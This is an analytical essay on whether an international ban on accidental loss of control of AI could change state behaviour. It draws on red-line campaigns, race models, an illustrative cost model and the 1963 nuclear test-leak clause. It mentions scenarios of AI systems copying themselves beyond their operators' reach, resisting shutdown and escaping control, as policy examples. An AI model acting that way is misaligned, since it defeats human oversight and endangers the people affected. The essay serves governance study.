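# Prohibiting accidental loss of control of AI: can a ban on an unintended outcome bind states?

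## What a ban on losing control of AI says, and the objection to it

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developers and operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, a program might copy itself to a computer outside its laboratory and keep running there after engineers tried to shut it down. Since 2024, groups of scientists, and later former heads of state and Nobel laureates, have asked governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI, called red lines, that would cover loss of control. But no government wants to lose control of its AI systems, so a treaty clause against it may forbid something that nobody was going to choose.

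### What counts as losing control

Treaty drafters will find that people use "loss of control" to mean different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from technical papers, policy reports and draft laws. One of the widest, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", among much else. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, uses a far narrower definition, under which people have lost control only if they have "no clear path to regaining control". A state would breach a ban based on the senators' wording every day, whereas nobody could establish a breach under the Singapore wording until the chance of recovery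 had almost gone.

The Apollo researchers' own answer is to grade the thing. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They ended up with three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, though possible.
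- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction.

The researchers put the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage at which US agencies start to treat an event as national. Their map is too rough for a tribunal to decide a case with, because the axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, economic impact stands in for both measures, and the researchers warn that none of the borders is exact.

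A scale of severity does help a drafter see where a ban could be useful. If strict loss of control means extinction, nobody would be left to hear a complaint that a state had broken the ban. At the other end of the scale, most deviations look like ordinary software faults. That leaves the middle of the range, plus the deviations that someone tried and failed to stop. A definition based on authorisation and prompt correction, rather than damage, covers both. It also covers a system that ran out of control for a week without causing damage, which would rank very low on the scale but which a regulator would badly want to know about.

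*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control by degrees, to AI far short of superintelligence, and without any AI gaining control of anything. It is enough that AI disrupts something they relied on, such as the food supply. This is too broad for a treaty clause, since it would cover a good part of economic life. But every draft should reflect the paper's point that control always belongs to someone in particular. The developer of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) may still be able to switch it off while the hospital whose network it has entered can do nothing. A clause that refers only to "human control" leaves unclear which of them must have lost it.

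Loss of control in this sense is an accident, unlike misuse. If someone orders an AI system to attack a power grid and it does, they have not lost control of it, because it did as it was told. Chin and colleagues report that a common classification in the field separates misuse from misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They place what people usually call loss of control close to misalignment. Stix and colleagues add malfunction as a second cause, and argue that it might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

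The objection applies only to outcomes that everyone involved would rather avoid, where it is unclear what a prohibition adds. A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system is not empty, because it restrains a choice that a general staff might make. The same is true of a ban covering the mixed case, in which a person deliberately releases a self-copying program, hoping that no one will be able to recall it.

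### Red lines, and who has asked for them

A red line is an agreed limit on AI behaviour, use or development that must never be crossed. The idea reached diplomats largely through two documents.

In March 2024, senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists misuse and loss of control as separate sources of catastrophic risk and proposes five red lines, on self-copying or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The scientists also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, and require developers to show that their systems would not cross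 the red lines.

The second document, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has many more signatories. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it and launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers don't endorse a particular list of red lines. They offer examples, some about what people may do with AI and some about what AI systems may do, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Loss of control came up in every workshop they held afterwards, as one of six recurring areas of risk.

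The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records one such session, held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Participants named several obstacles to red lines on loss of control: any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, tests may fail to reveal what a system is really pursuing, and governments would probably claim exemptions for national security.

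The demand for a rule on loss of control is well documented, but a finished text of the rule is not. The Beijing scientists wrote about particular behaviours, while the organisers of the Global Call list examples under the heading of loss of control. A negotiator in a hurry could turn that heading into a clause such as "No Party shall allow an AI system to escape human control". That would be an outcome ban, a rule that forbids a result without saying what anyone must do to avoid it. This version is the most exposed to the objection and probably the easiest to get signed.

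### Where the request stands

The organisers of the *Global Call* published the steps they hoped for, so progress is fairly easy to check. They hoped first that states would endorse a few initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration built on seven broad principles, from human capital to energy efficiency. On security, the declaration favoured "industry-led voluntary measures". The organisers next hoped for a set of red lines in an outcome document from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that after the dialogue opened, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told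 governments not to wait for a structure that all 193 member states could accept. The dialogue meets again in New York in 2027.

The organisers' goal for the end of 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch talks on a binding treaty. The closest step so far is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders backed it at the start, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. In the call, which is not binding, the leaders ask developers to test their models before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification.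 By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

A day after the launch, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

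Then, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He wants the framework within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. With five weeks of 2026 left, the request for an agreement has led to several requests for talks but no agreement.

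The organisers have meanwhile backed a more specific measure. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September with CeSIA and The Future Society, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Companies pursue this activity on purpose, and the statement may be a sign that the campaigners too think limiting it would work better than a general ban on bad outcomes.

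A treaty would also have little national law to copy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found are in binding law. The prohibitions address what a person or company does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A rule about systems that act in ways nobody intended would have few domestic precedents outside the two countries where most of the leading developers work.

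### The objection

Critics object that a treaty clause forbidding loss of control of AI would change little. A government that lost control of a powerful AI system could suffer badly, so it would try to avoid that with or without a treaty. The clause therefore rules out nothing that any government wanted to do, and states could sign it, carry on as before, and believe they had dealt with the problem. A law against road accidents would have the same weakness if it replaced every other traffic rule. No driver sets out to crash, and careless drivers, who already risk their own lives, would mostly drive as they did before. The clause also regulates neither how fast laboratories move nor how many checks they make, so it wouldn't address worries about either.

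The comparison is imperfect because drivers choose their speed, and a penalty for crashing might change that choice. How much a penalty would change a state's choice depends on who bears the losses from an accident. But most defenders of red lines would add three kinds of duties to the ban anyway. A precaution duty requires stated safety measures whether or not any harm follows. A reporting duty requires a state or a developer to tell others about an incident within a set time. A development limit forbids building or training certain AI systems, either outright or until the developer meets certain conditions.

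### Result and conduct

Lawyers have long distinguished obligations of result from obligations of conduct, and the distinction shows what changes when a drafter adds such duties. The first kind requires a party to bring about or avoid an outcome, while the second requires it to make a proper effort, and the outcome does not determine whether it did.

A family hires a firm to move a piano. If the contract promises that the piano will arrive undamaged, and another car hits the van and damages it, the firm has broken the contract, however well it packed. If the contract instead promises padding, straps and two trained movers, and the firm provided them, it has kept the contract, and the family must seek compensation elsewhere. If the movers load the piano without padding or straps and it arrives undamaged anyway, they have kept the first contract but broken the second. They broke it before the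 van left, so the family can complain before any damage occurs.

A ban on losing control of AI is an obligation of result. A state whose laboratories skipped every safeguard would comply with it until control was lost, while a state that had taken every precaution anyone could ask for would be in breach after a single unlikely failure. A duty to take precautions is an obligation of conduct, and other states can invoke it before anything has gone wrong, provided they have some way to find out what the laboratories are doing.

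The choice of verb matters because international lawyers usually read a duty to "prevent" an event as a duty of conduct. A clause telling states to prevent loss of control might therefore require only effort, even if its drafters intended more. The standard of effort would then be due diligence, which includes proper control over private companies. That control is most of what matters for AI, because companies build nearly all of the leading systems. But unless the clause specifies what due diligence requires, each state can argue that it did enough.

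A drafter therefore has to ask first whether the rule would change what any state does, because if it would not, better wording will not help. The drafter then has to decide whether the clause forbids the outcome itself or some behaviour of AI systems that an inspector could recognise. Only after that can the drafter choose which duties to attach, whether precautions, reports, limits on development or some mixture. The last step is to decide how to judge a breach. This has to be settled before signature, because AI systems have already got past their operators' limits in 2026, and states would argue about how the clause applies to events like those.

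## Testing whether the ban would change what a state does

The objection to a ban on losing control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule constrains a state only if it makes the state forgo something it would otherwise choose.
2. No state would choose to lose control of its AI systems.
3. So a ban on losing control constrains no state.

The second premise is hard to deny. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that AI development should always be "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The first premise is slightly too strong, because a rule can also be useful by giving other states grounds for complaint or by helping a safety agency win an argument with its own finance ministry. Still, anyone who claims that a clause will make the world safer should be able to name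 someone who would act differently because of it.

### The leaders' pledges

People who argue that a ban would not change what states do have mostly had other agreements in mind. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, never AI systems, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that they agreed so easily because handing over the decision was "something they would never have considered anyway". The commentator argues that politicians do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to launch. A study of more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's requests for AI proposals found none about nuclear decisions. The commentator calls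 measures of this kind "purely symbolic" and would rather see governments limit hypersonic missiles, which they are building now and which leave leaders less time to think.

If that is right, even a ban on a deliberate act can have no effect, because it may forbid something nobody wants to do. The pledge could still restrain a general staff, but evidence from Chinese procurement suggests that few officers were asking for the option.

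The United States had sought the same pledge from Xi a year earlier, at their summit in November 2023, but did not get it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that Washington would not have had to "give up" anything, because it had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The article suggests that this may have made the offer less attractive to Beijing, since people tend to value a concession less when an adversary proposes it. The United States was also cautious in 2023, when it removed a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons from a declaration on military AI to avoid deterring other states from endorsing it. A pledge can require almost nothing new of its signatories and still take a year to negotiate, so a drafter can't infer from difficult talks that a clause has substance.

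Officials who worked on the 2024 pledge disagree about its value. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal", which showed that the United States and China could agree on something about AI. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, is more guarded. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the pledge was sensible but is no template for agreements that would hold back China's development of AI. He thinks nuclear launch is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, notes more generally that countries tend to resist bans on weapons that have proved useful.

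Donald Trump and Xi tried something broader when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version he gave, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that an AI system makes. In the other, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The broad version would prevent an air-defence battery from firing at incoming drones by itself, which is a capability armies want. Under the narrow version armies would give up almost nothing, since few generals would let software start a war. Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", as one would expect of a pledge that requires neither side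 to give anything up.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work and that, according to VOA, it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approved each recommendation within two seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording.

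At the same meeting, Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This statement is very close to a ban on loss of control, but Xi could make it without committing any Chinese laboratory to anything.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) says that few people would dispute the aims of recent accords on AI safety, but that the texts are unclear about how anyone would carry them out. It also says that states cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. If both complaints hold, governments will break the promises that matter and keep only those that require no sacrifice.

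### Treaties that ask for little

Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only mean that the treaties they chose were easy to keep. Political scientists have studied this problem in other fields. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and concluded that punishment is not very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with the example of a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. A school board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a neighbouring district, finds about the same number in each, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

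To control for this, Downs and his colleagues measure a treaty's depth of cooperation, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some celebrated agreements are shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before states had ratified the treaty.

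Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat. In a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and consider lowering them together, each can support a cut of 5 per cent by threatening to abandon the deal for just two periods if the other cheats. As the cut grows, the profit from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even the threat of abandoning the deal for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. Trade law has developed roughly as the model predicts, since governments made retaliation almost automatic when they tightened the rules in the 1990s.

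Downs and his colleagues admit that some cases fit their theory poorly. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race had no provisions for punishment, yet they included deep cuts, among them a reduction of about 40 per cent in the strategic warheads they covered. Downs and his colleagues suspect that these cuts were less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but this shows how much the measure of depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without a treaty. They suggest estimating that roughly from the situation on the day of signature, or from the trend leading up to it.

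A drafter can apply the same test to AI by comparing what each country's laboratories would do next year with no treaty and what they would do under the clause. A bare ban on losing control seems likely to change very little, so its depth is close to zero.

Other states would also learn even less from the compliance record of such a ban than from a record of tariffs. A government sets its tariffs and anyone can look them up, whereas losing control is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a reckless state runs a 5 per cent risk of losing control each year, and a careful state runs a 1 per cent risk. The reckless state has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and the careful state has about a 90 per cent chance. If neither had an accident, both would have perfect records, and diplomats might credit the treaty even if it had changed nothing.

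### States choose the odds

The best reply to the objection is that "choose" can refer to the accident or to its risk. No state chooses the accident, but every state with an AI industry chooses how likely it is, or lets its companies choose. Someone decides whether to test a new system on a computer with no internet connection, how many engineers watch it, and whether to delay a release when a test gives a strange result. Similarly, a government that tests nuclear weapons underground does not want radioactive gas to leak out, but it decides how deep to bury the device. The second premise is therefore true only of the accident, and a rule could make a state forgo some of the risk.

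Traffic law makes drivers take less risk by forbidding them to speed. A penalty for crashing might be enough for careful drivers, but drivers may not think enough about the harm a crash would do to pedestrians, and many believe they are too skilled to crash. Some could never pay for the damage, and some would die in the crash. A speed limit addresses all of these problems, and police can enforce it even on an empty road.

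Speed limits also help drivers who would prefer to go slowly. A courier paid by the parcel loses work if he drives at a safe speed while others race. If all couriers keep to a limit, none loses work to the rest, and all face less danger. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* make the same point about AI companies, arguing that without common rules, "safety-conscious actors are going to be disadvantaged".

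So the objection fails logically, because banning an accident can reduce the risks that states take. Whether it would reduce them enough to matter depends on the size of the penalty and the strength of the other factors in a state's decision.

### A model with numbers

An invented example makes it easier to compare these forces. The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

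Suppose that a state spends x billion dollars on precautions, and that its probability of losing control is then 0.2·e^(−0.1x). With no precautions the risk is 20 per cent, and every further $7 billion roughly halves it. Precautions also slow the state's laboratories down, so each dollar of precaution costs another r dollars in lost lead over rivals. If the state loses control, it counts the harm as L billion dollars. It picks the x that minimises its total expected cost:

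(1 + r)x + L · 0.2·e^(−0.1x)

An extra billion of precautions costs the state 1 + r billion. It also removes about a tenth of whatever risk is left, which is worth 0.1 × risk × L. The state stops spending when these two amounts are equal. At that point the residual risk, meaning the probability of an accident that remains after the precautions the state has chosen, is:

residual risk = (1 + r) / (0.1L)

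| Situation | r | L ($ billion) | Spending on precautions ($ billion) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race, state counts only its own losses | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 1% |
| No race, state counts losses abroad as well | 0 | 5,000 | 46 | 0.2% |
| Race, state counts only its own losses | 4 | 1,000 | 14 | 5% |
| The same race, with an even chance of a $100 billion fine | 4 | 1,050 | 14.4 | 4.8% |
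| Both rivals keep a precaution duty and trust each other to | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 1% |

The state in the top row has no rivals and wants no accident, but it still accepts a 1 per cent risk of one because spending another billion dollars on precautions would reduce its expected losses by less than a billion. If the accident would also do $4,000 billion of damage in other countries, and the state took that damage as seriously as its own, it would spend half as much again on precautions and cut the risk to a fifth. A race has a larger effect in the opposite direction. When each dollar spent on precautions also loses the state four dollars' worth of its lead, it spends less than half of what it would without rivals, and the risk rises to 5 per cent.

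Under the ban, other states agree to fine any state that loses control $100 billion, and the state in our example thinks there is an even chance that they would do it. The expected harm from an accident rises from $1,000 billion to $1,050 billion. The state spends about half a billion dollars more on precautions, and the risk falls from 5 per cent to about 4.8. To get the risk down to 1 per cent by fines alone, the others would have to threaten $8 trillion at the same odds. The ban therefore changes very little in this example, though critics are wrong to claim that it can change nothing.

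The duty in the bottom row lowers the risk much more, even though it needs no fine for accidents. If both rivals must take precautions costing $30 billion, and each trusts the other to do so, neither falls behind the other, so the extra cost r disappears and the risk falls to 1 per cent.

That trust is hard to establish, as the example shows. Suppose a state's lead depends on the difference between its own spending on precautions and its rival's. If both race, each bears a total expected cost of about $64 billion in precautions and likely harm. If both keep the duty, that cost falls to about $40 billion. But a state that secretly went back to spending $14 billion while its rival kept to $30 billion would gain about another $40 billion. The two could instead agree to spend $46 billion each, which would bring the risk down to 0.2 per cent. Each would then bear a cost of about $48 billion, still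 less than in the race, but the gain from secret cheating would rise to about $113 billion. Downs and his colleagues found the same pattern in tariffs. A deeper duty is worth more to the world but takes more inspection or punishment to sustain.

The model treats the state as a single decision-maker that calculates carefully, although ministries and companies disagree about risks. It also ignores the damage that a state would suffer from a rival's accident, and nobody knows how risk actually varies with spending. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the broader result that a modest fine hardly changes a state's choice, while a change in what it fears from its rivals can change that choice a lot.

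### How strong is the race?

Much then depends on r, how much a state loses by falling behind. Leaders talk as if that loss would be large. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News. In the same report, Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but find it very difficult to act together because of the value they place on AI for competition.

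In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The danger can rise when there are more teams and when the teams are more averse to a rival winning. It also rises when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that learns it is only slightly behind may be tempted to cut corners to catch up. A transparency clause that reveals capabilities could therefore increase the danger. The invented example above suggests that information about a rival's precautions would reduce it, because it allows each side to trust the other.

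A more recent paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.) In the paper's model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a coefficient of rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country becomes less secure if it pauses for safety while its rival carries on, so both do less safety work than would be best for them jointly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

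*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a less bleak view, argued by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it can count on the other's restraint, and races only out of fear. They think that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so restraint is the only sensible course for either side. If they are right, inspections that reassure both sides may be enough to make a ban work. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a fully reassured state still wants to cheat, so it needs to fear some punishment.

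Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into caution. In his model, two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful system. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both of them no matter who caused it. Each rival compares going first with going second. The shared loss is part of both prospects, so it cancels out and leaves only the prize. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys even though it expects the whole venture to do more harm than good. He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the invented example, by contrast, a racing state that counts ten times the harm accepts a tenth of the risk.

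The two models differ in what a state can control. In the example, a state's own precautions make its own accident less likely, so it has a reason to take them. In Tan's model, states are already racing, and a state that waits is not protected, because its rival will deploy anyway and may ruin both. Real governments are probably somewhere in between. A US laboratory can isolate its own systems but cannot control what happens in a Chinese laboratory. The more a government believes that disaster would come from abroad whatever it does at home, the more it will reason like the states in Tan's model, and the less any penalty tied to the size of the disaster will help.

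A precaution duty may also be easier to agree on early, before rivals have got far ahead of what they know how to control. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable as long as the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models companies rather than states, also suggests that acting early helps. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and companies risk disaster whenever their systems get ahead of it. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, two companies that are level with each other both pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is for both to race for ever.

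### Where the objection survives

The objection to a ban still holds in three situations, and a drafter may face all three in one negotiation.

A state may already take nearly all of the harm into account. If an accident would stay largely within its own borders, or if its leaders think that losing control could kill everyone, the threat of a fine adds almost nothing to its reasons for being careful. The state in the second row of the table, which counts $5,000 billion of harm, would respond to the same $100 billion fine by lowering its risk from 0.2 per cent to 0.198 per cent. Such a state needs a reason to believe that its rivals will be careful too, and a clause that only forbids the outcome doesn't provide one. A ban with penalties is more useful where most of the damage would fall abroad, for example when an AI agent escapes onto servers in thirty other countries. A duty to pay for that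 damage makes the state count losses it would otherwise ignore.

The objection also holds when a government does not believe in the risk. Officials from the United States and China met in Geneva in 2024 for their first talks on the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway systems as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Sullivan said that the Chinese saw misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" because they were concentrating on applying AI across their economy. Daniel Remler, who took part for the US State Department, doubts Chinese claims to have no interest in AGI and to know little about its risks. McGuire thinks that Beijing uses such talks to gain access to American technology. Evidence might persuade a government that sincerely doubts the danger, but it would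 do little to sway one that claims to doubt it as a bargaining tactic.

In the invented example, a government that greatly underestimates the risk spends nothing on precautions, even with the fine. It counts $1,000 billion of harm but thinks the risk without precautions is one in a thousand, when it is one in five. It expects its first $1 billion of precautions to save it only about $100 million, or $105 million with the fine, so it runs the full 20 per cent risk. Without a race, it would start spending only if it thought the initial risk was above 1 per cent, and in the race only above 5 per cent. Such a government might sign a bare ban more readily than any other, because it would be promising to avoid something it thinks will not happen. It would probably resist a precaution duty, which would cost it money, and that resistance is some evidence that the duty would change its behaviour.

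Belief matters just as much to people who want to prohibit superintelligence altogether. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would rush ahead if it understood that the technology would kill everyone, its own leaders included. The page suggests that people who expect some country to defect are picturing leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It concedes that some governments may see the odds that way, and so calls for monitoring and, if necessary, force. This view conflicts with Tan's, because his players know the danger and race anyway. If the page is right, the most useful thing a negotiator can do is convince the other side of the danger, but if Tan is right, the negotiator also has to make victory less valuable, for example by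 getting rivals to share the winner's gains.

A remaining problem is that after the worst accidents there may be nobody to punish, or nobody able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the ordinary version of this, known as the judgment-proof problem, in the 1980s. Someone with $10,000 who might cause $1 million of damage can lose only $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make him careful enough. A company worth $100 billion is in the same position if its AI system could do $1,000 billion of damage. With the numbers used above and no race, it would spend about $7 billion on precautions and leave a risk of 10 per cent. In the race it would spend nothing. Shavell concluded that the case for regulating people's conduct in advance is stronger when they cannot pay for the harm they may do or are likely to escape a lawsuit.

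States rarely go bankrupt in this way, but collecting from them is harder. No court can seize the treasury of a nuclear power, so the example gives the fine only an even chance of being collected. If an accident killed everyone, no court or claimant would be left to enforce liability. Tan recognises this, but thinks the threat of liability would still deter people beforehand. He argues that the failures that lead to extinction have the same cause as those that merely cost billions, and that a developer about to release a system cannot tell which it risks. That is a fair point about companies that courts can force to pay. But Tan's own calculation requires liability equal to twice the loss that the catastrophe inflicts on each of the two players, and no state could pay that for a catastrophe of the size he has in mind.

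Campaigners for red lines largely accept this. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, says that fines and criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". It compares red lines on the behaviour of AI systems to the safeguards against reactor meltdowns and plane crashes. A nuclear operator has to show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before it switches the reactor on, and the campaigners want AI developers to do the same before they release a system. They admit that developers of today's large language models probably could not. Such a rule would make developers forgo something they would otherwise choose, because a developer that could not show its system was safe enough would have to keep a finished product off the market.

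## A treaty clause that forbade an accident: leaks from underground nuclear tests

States have tried banning an accident before. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They could still test underground, provided that no radioactive debris spread outside their own territory. No government wanted an underground test to leak, since a leak contaminated its own land first and could wreck expensive instruments. If the objection to accident bans is right, this condition should have had no effect.

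### What the clause forbids

Article I of the treaty, as printed in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1963), commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" certain nuclear explosions. Its first paragraph covers explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The second covers explosions in any other environment if they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the ..." that controls the site. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

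The second paragraph covers unintended leaks because it depends only on what the explosion causes. It has no exception for accidents and sets no minimum quantity. A government that buried its bomb as deep as engineers advised would still be in breach if gas escaped through a crack and drifted over the border, while a careless government would not be if the wind kept the gas inside its own territory. The clause is therefore an obligation of result. It prescribes no precautions, unlike the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, in which each side promised to maintain its safeguards.

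The clause on nuclear tests does differ from one like "No Party shall allow an AI system to escape human control". It forbids an explosion, which a government sets off on purpose on a day it chooses. The officials who order the test can't be sure whether it will break the treaty, but they know exactly when they are taking the risk, and they can call it off.

The clause also closed a loophole. In the 1950s the United States fired two underground tests at depths of about 5 and 20 metres, and both blew craters in the desert. If the treaty had allowed all underground tests, a state could have kept testing much as before by using shallow pits.

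### American tests before and after Baneberry

American engineers started trying to contain explosions well before the treaty. The fullest account is the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for the US Congress. Its chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* traces the work to public alarm about fallout in the mid-1950s. In July 1957 the weapons laboratories fired a bomb at the bottom of an open shaft, which let radioactive gas escape. Two months later, in a test called Rainier, they completely contained an explosion of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

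They used Rainier to derive a rule for how deep to bury a bomb, which was 300 feet times the cube root of its yield in kilotons. The first test fired at exactly that depth, in October 1958, broke through the surface, so they added a few hundred feet to the rule. For years they had no good theory of why most explosions stayed underground, and early explanations amounted to what the chapter calls a "mystical magical membrane".

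Containment improved after the treaty began restricting leaks in 1963. Many tests still leaked, though mostly in amounts too small to detect outside the Nevada Test Site. On 18 December 1970, a 10-kiloton test called Baneberry opened a fissure in the ground and sent radioactive gas and debris into the air.

The laboratories had buried Baneberry 278 metres down, according to *Calculational examination of the Baneberry event*. Under the rule of thumb the laboratories used in 1989, a bomb with a maximum yield of 10 kilotons needs to be about 263 metres deep, so the hole met that standard. Investigators first blamed an undetected water table. Later analysts rejected that explanation and pointed to three features of the site: waterlogged clay too weak to hold the gas in, a buried ridge of hard rock that reflected the blast, and a nearby fault that let the gas escape. The exact cause remained uncertain.

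Monitors tracked the debris as far as the Canadian border. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* records that the leak raised concern about safety and treaty compliance. The United States stopped testing for seven months while the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, examined its practices.

The main result was a stronger review panel. The commission added more experts on rock and groundwater to its Test Evaluation Panel and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel, which first met in March 1971. Before each test, the laboratory in charge presented its plan for the hole and the plugs, and the US Geological Survey checked the geology. Each panel member then graded the plan A for high confidence that it would prevent a leak, B for less but still adequate confidence, or C for some doubt. The rules required members to ignore the cost, schedule and purpose of the test.

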